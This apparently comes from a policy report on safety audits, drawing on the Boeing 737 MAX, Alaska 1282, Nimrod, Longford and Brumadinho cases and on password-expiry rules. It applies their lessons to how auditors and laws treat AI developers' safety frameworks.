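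The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from an estimated 600,000 pages of records. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing was not required to tell the FAA about this result, and the committee found no evidence that any of the four delegated employees who knew about it told the agency.

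In June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They noted that calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee with authority delegated by the FAA also agreed.

Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare kind of high-speed turn. In March 2016 its managers approved a more powerful version that could also act at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request.

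The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessment as MCAS changed, and had not identified how the changes might add to the crew's workload. None of the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and the analysis was spread over so many of them that the reviewers found it hard to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. MCAS had also been removed from the draft manual, and the FAA group that decided on pilot training was not fully aware of the system.

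On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea. Another false sensor reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March.

Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the rules. The House committee replied that two crashes of a compliant plane proved the rules were flawed. The international reviewers partly agreed, writing that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". They confirmed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for modified designs, but asked the FAA to recheck whether the plane met three rules, including one on the contents of the flight manual.

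The MAX was not compliant in at least one respect. Its approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing knew this and kept delivering the planes. A compliance review that tested the alert on a finished aircraft would have caught the fault, but not the decision to rely on one sensor.

An AI developer can also make a model or safeguard more powerful after assessing it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review AI companies after major changes as well as periodically. MCAS is a good argument for this, but it also suggests that the company should not be the only judge of which changes are major.

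### The employees who noticed

Boeing's delegated employees raised the right questions. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its own review of the MAX. But Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the employee did not take them to the FAA.

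A Boeing survey from November 2016 may help explain the silence. Among the delegated employees who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues kept quiet. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer either survey, so the percentages could overstate how common these views were among all staff.

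The House committee blamed excessive delegation. The international reviewers thought delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved, and put more weight on a shortage of experienced FAA engineers. The evidence fits the reviewers' view somewhat better, because people inside Boeing spotted both dangers years before the crashes. An FAA that did all the work itself with too few specialists might not have spotted either. But the Boeing employees had no safe and routine way to tell the FAA. The committee also noted that some instances of withholding information did not break FAA rules, so checking the delegates' compliance would not have exposed them.

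Boeing delegates had a formal duty to represent the regulator, and even that was not enough. Staff who test models at an AI company have no such duty and act only for their employer.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. Four bolts should have held the plug in place, and even one could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing* reported that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the bolts and that the plug had crept upwards over 154 earlier flights.

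The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reconstructed how the bolts went missing. Its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), starts on 1 September 2023, when Boeing staff noted five faulty rivets beside the plug. A contractor for the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, recorded that the rivets had been replaced, but Boeing's inspectors found the rivets "just painted over". According to Spirit, the mechanic had confused the plane with another.

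To replace the rivets properly, someone had to open the plug and take out the bolts. Boeing required a removal record for this. The record would have listed the steps for putting the parts back and required an inspector to sign off the result. A manager's entry in the work log on 17 September noted that any removal had to be written up first. The next day someone opened the plug, and nobody created the record. The one employee who regularly did this job was on leave.

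Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when none of the workers allowed to do so were on duty. On 20 September a quality inspector signed off the job without looking at the aircraft, after confirming that the steps on file had signatures. The file had no removal record, so it did not show that anyone had touched the plug, and by then interior panels covered it.

### A procedure that grew with every finding

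The removal record existed for a good reason, but its instructions were very hard to use. They ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing had substantively revised them 11 times in ten years, partly in response to audits and FAA findings. A Boeing executive explained that when staff failed to follow the procedure, the company tried to clarify it or add information, and it became steadily more complex. Checks on compliance had therefore helped to make the procedure harder to follow. The NTSB reasoned that people tend to choose whatever takes least effort when a tool is cumbersome, so they may wrongly conclude that they don't need a record.

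Staff appear to have usually followed the procedure for door plugs. Boeing found records of 62 occasions since 2018 when workers had opened or removed one, but that count leaves out any openings nobody recorded. The inspections after the accident are better evidence. They covered 169 of the 171 aircraft under the FAA's emergency order, and every inspected plug had its bolts.

Boeing and the FAA had years of warning about the procedure for removing parts. It featured in 16 compliance cases between 2018 and 2023, and Boeing's internal auditors repeatedly found workers removing parts without authorisation. Boeing responded by retraining staff, rewriting the procedure and sending out 12 written alerts, one of them less than two months before someone opened the plug. The FAA accepted each remedy, but the problem continued.

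The FAA's routine audits were of little help. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at the factory and reported 68 suspected violations, but cited the removal procedure in none of them. They filed 33 under "manufacturing process control", a category so broad that repeated failures of one procedure could go unnoticed. The FAA usually destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made old patterns harder to see. Its system for targeting audits rated the factory as high risk, but the factory's production volume and similar factors were enough to guarantee that rating. The inspectors did not know how the system chose which areas they should examine.

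The NTSB concluded that Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight caused the accident and that the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning contributed to it. After the accident, the FAA audited the 737 production line again and found problems in process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. It also stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production and put more inspectors in the factory.

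Boeing has since rewritten the procedure, trained staff in it, and designed a plug whose safety depends less on paperwork. Extra catches would stop the plug from moving upwards even without bolts, and workers could not fit the interior panels until the catches were engaged. Removed bolts would hang visibly from cords. As of May 2025, Boeing expected to start fitting the new design in 2026, once the FAA certified it.

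### Aviation's safety record

These failures occurred in an industry that was already very safe. In October 2019, the chair of the international review said that the worldwide five-year average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At that rate, someone who flew once a day would, on average, be in a fatal crash about once every 7,000 to 8,000 years. Only one passenger had died in an accident on a U.S. airline in more than ten years.

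The chair credited certification with a major role. That is plausible, since regulators have spent decades turning the lessons of accidents into design rules. But engines, pilot training and air traffic control have improved over the same decades, and an industry-wide average cannot separate their effects from those of certification.

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, requires its members to pass an audit of areas such as flight operations and maintenance, and other airlines can volunteer for it. As with hospital accreditation, comparing airlines that pass with the rest could make the audit look more effective than it is, because well-run airlines with modern fleets and strict national regulators are more likely to pass. Researchers could instead compare the same airlines before and after their first audit, but fatal crashes are so rare that researchers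 would have to count lesser incidents. Airline auditors also cannot find faults that the manufacturer built into the plane.

### Reporting without blame

The aviation sector also tries to learn from errors before they kill anyone. It relies on what safety specialists call a just culture, in which an organisation does not punish honest mistakes but makes clear what conduct it will not accept. The FAA applies a version of this to companies by taking no enforcement action against a manufacturer that promptly reports its own violation and fixes it.

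Of the 16 cases involving the removal procedure, Boeing reported nine itself and the FAA raised seven. Employees filed another 35 internal reports about the procedure between January 2019 and April 2024. Experienced workers also warned that new colleagues needed more training. Partly because of the recurring problems, Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals in June 2023, but had not finished it when the plug blew out. Boeing had reports of the hazard but was too slow to fix it.

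Most of the production staff the NTSB interviewed at the factory felt comfortable taking concerns to their managers, but few had used the formal reporting system. Some doubted that a report would achieve anything or feared it would count against them. Nobody has said who opened or closed the plug. One team leader, who did not trust the system's anonymity, felt at risk of reprisal while the company looked for the people involved.

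### Which records help

The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, another crew had the same fault on the same plane. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to flip two switches that cut power to the tail stabilizer, which MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain logged the warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew never learned what had saved the flight. The mechanic supplied photographs as proof of the sensor repair that preceded both flights, but investigators found that they showed a different aircraft.

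If the log had mentioned the two switches, the next pilots could have acted on that information, which might have saved 189 people. A removal record is similarly useful because it prompts an inspector to check the bolts. The photographs could satisfy someone looking for evidence of a repair but gave no information about this plane, and the final signature on the rivet job confirmed only that other signatures existed.

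Useful information can also exist outside the official file. On the evening someone closed the door plug, Boeing employees were texting about refitting the cabin. One message included a photograph of the closed plug with bolts missing from all three visible bolt locations. The employees had no removal record from which they could have learned that the empty holes mattered.

An AI developer could use something like a removal record. Suppose an engineer switches off a jailbreak filter for an afternoon to repair it. A short record could block the next release until someone had tested the filter again. If the engineer had to read 50 pages to find out whether the repair required a record, they might not make one. An auditor who read only the records would then miss the repair, so the auditor should also send the live system a forbidden request and see whether the filter stops it.

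## Why have disasters struck organisations that had passed audits?

A British military aircraft, an Australian gas plant and a Brazilian dam all passed outside safety checks not long before accidents that together killed 286 people. Investigators found that there had usually been warnings, but people had left a report unread, left a study undone or overruled a calculation. These cases show how audits fail, but not how often, because governments rarely investigate accidents that an audit prevented. Even an audit that passes most of the dangerous sites it checks can be useful, as long as people do not treat a pass as proof of safety.

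### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed into a bay in the lower fuselage and touched an exposed pipe that was at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system.

The Nimrod's design had been dangerous for decades. The manufacturers fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. From September 2002, regulations required military aircraft to have a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that a careful safety case would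 have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE's staff had to list and assess the aircraft's hazards, but they left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". They neither closed nor classified the fire risk from the hot pipe, hazard H73.

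At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading them. The ministry's team later went through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable".

In his speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed. Nobody had consulted the engineers there, who had spent years maintaining the aircraft. When a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, the people who wrote the safety case did not look again at hazard H73. Most of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for 30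 years.

### The missing study at Longford

Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia, had a safety management system that specialists considered world-class. It consisted of about 140 manuals and documents, according to Clarke (2000). In March and April 1998 an external team assessed the system and concluded that Esso was applying it successfully. On 25 September that year an explosion at the plant killed two workers and injured eight, and the fire that followed cut off Victoria's gas for weeks.

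Pumps that circulated warm oil stopped, and a heat exchanger that normally ran at around 100°C cooled to about −48°C, which made its steel brittle. Hours later staff got a pump going again, warm oil reached the cold steel, and the exchanger cracked open. The operators and their supervisors did not know that losing the oil was dangerous, and no current procedure covered it. One fitter, who had learned about the danger in the Navy, recognised it and left just before the explosion.

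The coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, explain how Esso had missed several chances to learn the same thing. Esso's rules required a hazard and operability study of each major existing plant. In such a study, a team goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature fell too low. Esso did the study for its newer gas plants but not for Gas Plant 1, the oldest, where the explosion happened, though it budgeted for one every year from 1995 to 1998. The Royal Commission that investigated the disaster found no satisfactory explanation for why the study was never done, and thought it inconceivable that one would have missed the factors behind the accident.

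Esso had assessed the plant's risks more broadly in 1994, but the assessors left out this type of hazard because they expected the detailed study to cover it in 1995. The next assessment was due in 1997, because Esso assessed its riskiest sites every three years. In 1996, Esso began assessing every site every five years instead, which moved the plant's next assessment to 1999.

On 28 August 1998 the plant's oil flow had failed in a similar way, but the equipment did not get cold enough to become brittle. Nobody reported it, because staff rarely reported a process upset unless it hurt someone or damaged something. The coroner noted that Esso had also failed to learn from experience before a 1989 fire on its Tuna oil platform. The circumstances of that fire resembled those of the Piper Alpha platform disaster in the North Sea the year before, and the industry had already received an interim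 report on that disaster.

At Longford, Esso failed to carry out one of its own safety procedures, which could have saved the plant. A simple compliance review, comparing a list of plants with a list of finished studies, would have found the gap. Longford is therefore a poor example of safety procedures getting in the way of safety. But the paperwork had made one thing worse. The instruction to shut down part of the plant if the oil stopped flowing was in an out-of-date manual known as the Red Book, but not in the official documents that staff were supposed to use.

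### The certificate at Brumadinho

Mines store their wet waste, called tailings, behind dams. On 25 January 2019, a tailings dam at an iron mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, owned by the mining company Vale, suddenly collapsed, and the mud killed 270 people. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019) explained in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* that camera recordings of the collapse helped engineers investigate its causes.

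An auditor found faults in the Brumadinho dam's drainage in 2003, according to an investigation summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho foi causada por uma normalização*. In 2010 the auditor recommended a study of liquefaction, in which waste that seems solid loses its strength and flows. Nobody did the study until 2014, and it used data from 2005 even though the dam had been enlarged twice since then. A 2016 study gave unfavourable results, and experts argued about which of two methods to use. The dam was at imminent risk of failure by one method and stable by the other, and it received its certificate.

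In 2017 a Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD began assessing the dam's factor of safety, which is the strength holding a dam up divided by the forces pushing it to fail. At a factor of 1, a dam is on the point of collapse. The subsidiary's safety audit found a factor of 1.09 for the case in which water cannot drain away quickly, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019). That 9% margin depended on unreliable measurements of water pressure. None of the instruments for detecting movement inside the dam had been correctly installed, and some readings were not labelled with the instrument they came from. With data that poor, nobody could be confident that the true factor was above 1.

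Hill (2019), in the BBC's *Brazil dam*, reported on internal emails seized by investigators. According to the emails, staff at TÜV SÜD had known about the liquefaction problem for around a year, and their analyses fell short of the official level required for a certificate. TÜV SÜD approved the dam anyway. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates from 2016 onwards. Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2023, *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges*), though the settlement does not establish that every accusation was true.

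The auditors at Brumadinho, unlike those in the Nimrod case, had done the calculation and seen the result. If the emails give a fair picture, more skilled engineers or a longer checklist would not have helped much. Vale's alleged manipulation suggests that the main problem was the auditors' relationship with the company, although experts had also disagreed about the right method before TÜV SÜD started work. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on an AI audit's result removes one source of pressure on auditors, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has some reason to please the developer.

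### How a danger gets through

Sometimes auditors examine the wrong thing. The 1994 risk assessment at Longford concentrated on broken equipment and operator mistakes. It contained no scenario with low temperatures or a loss of flow, so doing the same assessment more carefully would not have revealed the danger. Similarly, the safety assessment of the 737 MAX lagged behind changes to its software. In AI, thoroughly testing whether a model helps with nerve agents does not show whether it can break into computer networks.

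Auditors may also examine the documents rather than the practice. In the speech, Haddon-Cave quoted a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who had told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail disaster that audits tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Holden thought some auditors lacked the skill to do more, and others believed that nobody wanted more than a check against the accepted safety case. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Training would help auditors who lack the skill, but those who believe compliance is the whole job need different instructions.

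An auditor reading the manuals at Esso's Longford plant would have found a handover procedure and a working alarm system. A few hours in the control room might have revealed problems with both. Esso required a verbal handover and a written log at each change of shift. In the two days before the explosion, liquid had been building up to abnormal levels in one of the plant's towers, but the operators' log entries did not mention it, and the outgoing operator did not tell the incoming one. The alarms for this went off so often that operators had come to treat them as a nuisance.

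An auditor's dependence on the client can have subtler effects than a false certificate. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants wrote enormous safety cases partly to justify their invoices, and tended to give customers the answer they wanted. He recommended bringing the work in-house and giving the people who fly and repair the aircraft a major part in it. This is compatible with independent audits, because writing a safety case and checking one are different jobs. The maintenance engineers know where fuel leaks, but they may still need an outsider to challenge their assumptions, particularly that an aircraft is safe because it has flown for 30 years.

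Finally, auditors may find a problem that the organisation then resolves only on paper, or not at all. The ministry's team changed the status of H73 without making the aircraft any safer. At Brumadinho, the 2014 study technically fulfilled the auditor's recommendation, but it described the dam as it had been nine years earlier. The 1994 assessment at Longford found that staff could not quickly seal off the equipment inside Gas Plant 1 to cut off the fuel to a fire. Esso apparently did nothing about it. When a fire broke out four years later, it took more than two days to isolate all the pipes feeding it.

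In each of these cases, someone working for the organisation had noticed something important. A later auditor who asked whether the Nimrod team had dealt with H73 would truthfully have been told yes, because the record gave it a rating. The auditor would have learned more by asking what had changed on the aircraft.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

Disaster inquiries give a biased sample of audits. If an auditor refuses to certify a dam and the owner reinforces it, there is no collapse, no inquiry and probably no newspaper article. These cases alone therefore can't show that safety audits are nearly worthless. We would also need to know how auditors treated the sites where nothing went wrong.

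Suppose there are 1,000 industrial sites, of which 5% are dangerous. Auditors pass 90% of the safe sites and 60% of the dangerous ones.

| | Passed | Failed | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Dangerous | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |
| Share that is dangerous | 3.4% | 17.4% | 5% |

This audit misses most of the dangerous sites, and more than four-fifths of the sites it fails are safe. Yet a site that failed is about five times as likely to be dangerous as one that passed. A regulator with enough staff to inspect 115 sites closely would find 20 dangerous ones by choosing those that failed, compared with about six by choosing at random.

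A pass is less informative than a failure. It lowers the chance that a site is dangerous only from 5% to 3.4%, so about one passed site in 30 is still dangerous.

Suppose that one in ten of the dangerous sites has a disaster each year, so there are five disasters, and that nobody acts on the audits. On average, three of the five will be at sites that passed. Journalists could fairly report that most of the year's disasters struck sites with a clean audit. But if auditors had passed 90% of sites at random, the average would have been 4.5. The lower figure suggests that this audit works, though not very well.

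The same reasoning applies to the favourable opinions that auditors gave two-thirds of the companies that later corrected their accounts. Those opinions were informative if auditors gave them to nearly all other companies, but useless if they gave them to only two-thirds.

The percentages in the example are invented. Real ones would be hard to get because nobody has a list of the truly dangerous sites to compare with the audit results. The Nimrod, Longford and Brumadinho inquiries do not provide one.

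The inquiries do provide evidence about when a pass is uninformative. An audit is informative only if dangerous sites are less likely to pass than safe ones. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE's reports, so they would presumably have been as willing to sign off a bad one as a good one. In the example, an auditor like that would pass safe and dangerous sites at the same rate, and 5% of the passed sites would be dangerous, the same as before the audit. Pressure from clients could have the same effect or a worse one, since the owner of a sound dam has no need to pressure the auditor.

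### Can a pass make a site more dangerous?

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. Allford raised the same worry about the chemical and oil industries in *The process safety audit*, asking whether the audit had become "a corporate comfort blanket". Investigators had criticised auditing after the Texas City disaster and the Buncefield fire, both in 2005. If managers relax after passing an audit, or a regulator stops visiting, the audit could in principle cause more accidents than it prevents.

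The example shows roughly how large this effect would have to be. Without an audit, the 50 dangerous sites have five disasters a year. If the owners of the 20 that fail fix them completely, the number drops to three. The 30 dangerous sites that pass would then have to become more than two-thirds likelier to have a disaster before the audit did more harm than good. If the owners fix only ten of the 20, that threshold falls to one-third. If the owners resolve all the findings only on paper, any loss of vigilance makes the audit harmful.

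The safe sites may matter more because there are so many of them. Suppose passing leads some of their managers to cut back on maintenance. If just over 20 of the 855 safe sites that passed (a little more than 2%) became dangerous as a result, that would cancel out the benefit of repairing the 20 dangerous sites that failed.

There is much less evidence about whether people relax this much. The inquiries found people who felt reassured, but that does not prove they would have been more careful without the audit. In the Nimrod case, at least some of the complacency came first. The people working on the safety case already believed the aircraft was safe, which helps explain why they did it so badly. The ministry might have kept flying the Nimrod in the same condition without the safety case, which cost £400,000.

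Longford is a clearer example of how the mere expectation of one check can weaken another. In 1994 the assessors deliberately left out process hazards because they expected a better study to cover them the next year. AI developers could make the same mistake if their own staff skip a difficult test because they believe outside evaluators will run it, while the evaluators assume the developer already has.

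The benefit of surprise inspections in American hospitals was brief, but that does not show false reassurance either. Staff may have returned to their normal level of care, whereas false reassurance would make them less careful than before because they had passed. To measure it, researchers would need to compare audited sites with similar unaudited ones, ideally with the audited sites chosen at random, as in some studies of workplace inspections. They would also need to look separately at the sites that passed, since repairs at the sites that failed could hide any harm.

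Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable, but rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would describe the remaining dangers instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe. He also agreed with two specialists at the University of York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a safety case should identify where further action is needed. A Nimrod safety case in that form would have had to show that 40% of the hazards were still open. An AI auditor who concludes that a developer has "substantially complied" could likewise list, on the same page, the dangers that nobody has tested for.

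## Why do safety procedures become hard to change once they are audited?

At Longford, Esso never carried out a study that could have prevented the explosion. Audits can also contribute to the opposite problem, ossification, in which staff keep following a procedure that no longer helps, even after better ones are known. One of the best-documented cases is the rule that people must change their passwords every few months, which has persisted only partly because of auditors. Researchers cast serious doubt on the rule in 2010, yet 45% of respondents to a German survey in 2023 said their companies still used it.

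### From useful test to audit criterion

Suppose an AI developer writes a 200-question biology test into its safety framework. At first the test is useful, because only models with dangerous knowledge score above 60%. An outside auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, which now includes running the test. Two years later every new model scores above 95%, so the test no longer separates the more dangerous models from the rest. The company's biologists would rather observe how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. But they keep running the old test, because the auditor would have to record a deviation if they skipped it and has nothing to report if they run it. Eventually those biologists leave, and nobody at the company remembers why the threshold was 60%.

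A computer can run 200 questions in minutes, so keeping this outdated test does little harm. An old procedure does more harm when it takes weeks of skilled work, or when managers still trust its result.

The company could amend the framework, but proposing that is riskier for an employee than adding the test was. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, whether or not staff perform a certain useless check. An employee who gets the check abolished has a one-in-20 chance of having to explain that decision to investigators within a year, whereas one who leaves it alone has followed the procedure. Adding a check is much safer for the employee. If 500 people each spend ten minutes a week on it, the company loses about 83 hours a week, but nobody is likely to ask the person who added it to justify the lost time.

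### Safety clutter

Safety researchers call the result safety clutter. A talk published by WorkSafe Queensland, an Australian regulator, defines it as the accumulation and persistence of safety work that does not contribute to operational safety. Clutter builds up when two departments demand the same form, when managers apply a rule for one dangerous job to every job, or when a procedure goes into more detail than the work needs.

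myosh, a vendor of safety software, quotes a study in which none of the organisations demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. Even deliberate attempts to simplify were likely to produce rules that were too general, and so more clutter. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes the same imbalance on building sites. After a serious accident, companies often introduced a blanket requirement that also covered work without the risk. One safety coordinator described a generic policy that was "still there, but it does not match what we actually do now".

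Audits can speed this up, because a company that receives a finding has to show that it responded, and adding a paragraph to the procedure is an easy way to do that. Boeing's instructions for removing parts grew to more than 50 pages partly in this way. But people can disagree about what is clutter. A worker who has never seen an accident may think a step is pointless when it was added because of one.

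Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, contrast two views of safety rules. In one, experts set fixed limits for the workforce, and every departure is a violation to suppress. In the other, rules are local and changeable, and a competent worker knows how to adapt them to the situation. A compliance review fits the first view much better, because an auditor needs a fixed text to compare the work with. Hale and Borys want to keep written rules but make monitoring and adapting them central to managing them. Workers would regularly discuss the rules with their supervisors, who would take problems to the technical and legal experts. The proposal is reasonable but unproven, since Hale and Borys offered it as a framework for others to test in the field.

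### What forced password changes achieved

The password rule had a sensible purpose. A change every 90 days would lock out anyone who had stolen the old password, and might come before an attacker trying every possible combination guessed the right one. By 2010 the practice had been standard for more than 25 years, but Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, found no measurements of how much it hindered an attacker.

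Researchers obtained the password histories of more than 10,000 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had made people change their passwords every three months. The passwords were scrambled, and the researchers' computers took several months to recover about 60% of them. The researchers then wrote a program that took a person's old password and tried small changes to it, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2".

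They tested the program on 7,752 accounts. For 17% of them, it could find the next password in fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on an ordinary login page. An attacker who had also stolen the file of scrambled passwords could make unlimited guesses, and the program then succeeded for 41% of accounts, in about three seconds each.

These figures probably overstate the danger for people with strong passwords, because the researchers could only study accounts where they had already cracked at least one password. They also imply that a forced change stopped the program in most accounts, so the rule gave some protection.

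Other research suggested that this protection was small and had drawbacks. Researchers at Carleton University calculated that frequent changes only slightly hinder an attacker who guesses passwords, according to a review by the FTC (2016), the American consumer protection agency. An intruder who gets in once may also install software that records the next password. At Carnegie Mellon University, people who were annoyed by the password policy chose weaker passwords than those who weren't, though the annoyance may not have been the cause. The FTC concluded that regular changes may do more harm than good in some cases, and recommended other defences, such as requiring a second proof of identity.

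The main American standards body, NIST, reversed its advice in 2017 and told organisations that they should not require regular password changes. Its 2025 revision strengthened "should not" to "shall not". NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* now requires a change only if there is evidence that a password has been compromised.

### Why companies kept the rule

For some years, standards contradicted each other on password expiry. In *On Password Expiration* (2019), the GitHub user m33x listed the payment-card industry's standard and Germany's information security agency, the BSI, as still favouring it, while NIST and its British counterpart opposed it. A shop that followed NIST's advice therefore risked an adverse finding in an audit of its card payments.

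Microsoft's recommended Windows settings also included a password expiry period, and SecurityWeek reported that they were intended partly as guidance for auditors. A company with better defences might sensibly have chosen a longer period or none, but an auditor comparing its settings with Microsoft's list would have found a discrepancy. Microsoft removed the expiry period from the list in 2019. Windows Central's *Microsoft drops baseline Windows 10 password expiration policy* quotes Microsoft's explanation that organisations could now choose what suited them "without contradicting our guidance".

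People also remembered the old advice and kept following it. For *Investigating the Password Policy Practices of Website Administrators*, Sahin, Al Roomi and colleagues interviewed 11 American administrators in 2021 and 2022. Seven still forced users to change their passwords, and six of those said it was standard practice. One had followed an outdated version of NIST's own guideline, and kept the rule despite suspecting that frequent changes led people to choose poor passwords. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) asked NIST for plainer wording because many security professionals still thought it recommended expiry.

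The best evidence on motives comes from Germany, where the BSI dropped its recommendation to change passwords regularly in early 2020. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, surveyed readers of the BSI's newsletter who were responsible for their companies' login systems. The share who described a 90-day rule fell from 33% in 2019 to 6% in 2023, but 45% still had a rule of some kind, and at least one company had replaced its 90-day period with a year. The share with a rule may have been higher among companies that pay less attention to the BSI.

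In 2023, 36 participants explained why their companies kept the rule. Seventeen said it improved security, which was the most common reason. Five cited official requirements, which one of them called "in my eyes outdated", and three cited customers. Four blamed their chief executive or internal policy. One company was getting rid of the rule but still had to convince its auditor.

Outside demands were therefore an obstacle, but fewer people mentioned them than believed in the rule. Outdated security practices also persist where no auditor is involved. Gerlitz and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which more than 20% of freelance developers stored passwords with MD5, a scrambling method that researchers had known to be broken since 2008. Audits can speed up change when the auditor's standard is up to date, although an old standard preserves the old rule. Companies certified under the BSI's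 scheme are audited every year and must renew their certificate every three years, so Gerlitz and colleagues expected new advice to reach them within three years.

The old rule was also easier to check than its replacement. Anyone can look up whether passwords expire after 90 days. The BSI wanted companies to detect stolen passwords instead, for example by noticing that someone had logged in from two places at once. Of 66 participants who answered a question about such checks, 25 said their companies had none. Some companies lacked the money or staff, and one participant said it was unclear how anyone could be certain a password was safe. AI developers will face the same difficulty if a better test of a model requires more judgement than the one it replaces.

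### What AI laws require when a framework changes

AI laws leave developers fairly free to amend their safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois Act requires a framework to cover how the company updates it. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, keep a log of how and why each version changed, and send updates to the AI Office within five business days.

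Neither California nor the European code requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before changing its framework. The developer with the outdated biology test could replace it this week and publish its reasons afterwards. AI frameworks should therefore be much easier to change than the password rule, which persisted in many standards that a company could not rewrite.

California arrived at this design after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as a more flexible law whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If legislators had put the biology test in the statute, they would have needed another law to remove it.

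Companies still have reasons to avoid amending a framework. A company that drops a test has to defend the decision in public, and critics may think it is removing a safeguard shortly before a launch. More officials may also end up reading the framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that share the main features of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If they pass with slightly different requirements, a developer might keep an old passage to avoid checking a new one against every law.

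### The incentive to promise little

Developers wrote their first frameworks as voluntary promises. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of such promises into public accountability. A company can now break the law by failing to keep a promise in its framework, even if the law never required what it promised.

Suppose two developers normally have biologists spend 100 hours testing each new model. The first writes "at least 100 hours" in its framework, and the second writes "appropriate testing by qualified experts". Before one release, a biologist at each company falls ill, and each team manages only 80 hours. The first developer has broken a commitment, while the second has probably complied, even though both did the same work. An auditor's report would make the first developer look worse, so its lawyers would have good reason to suggest the second's wording for next year.

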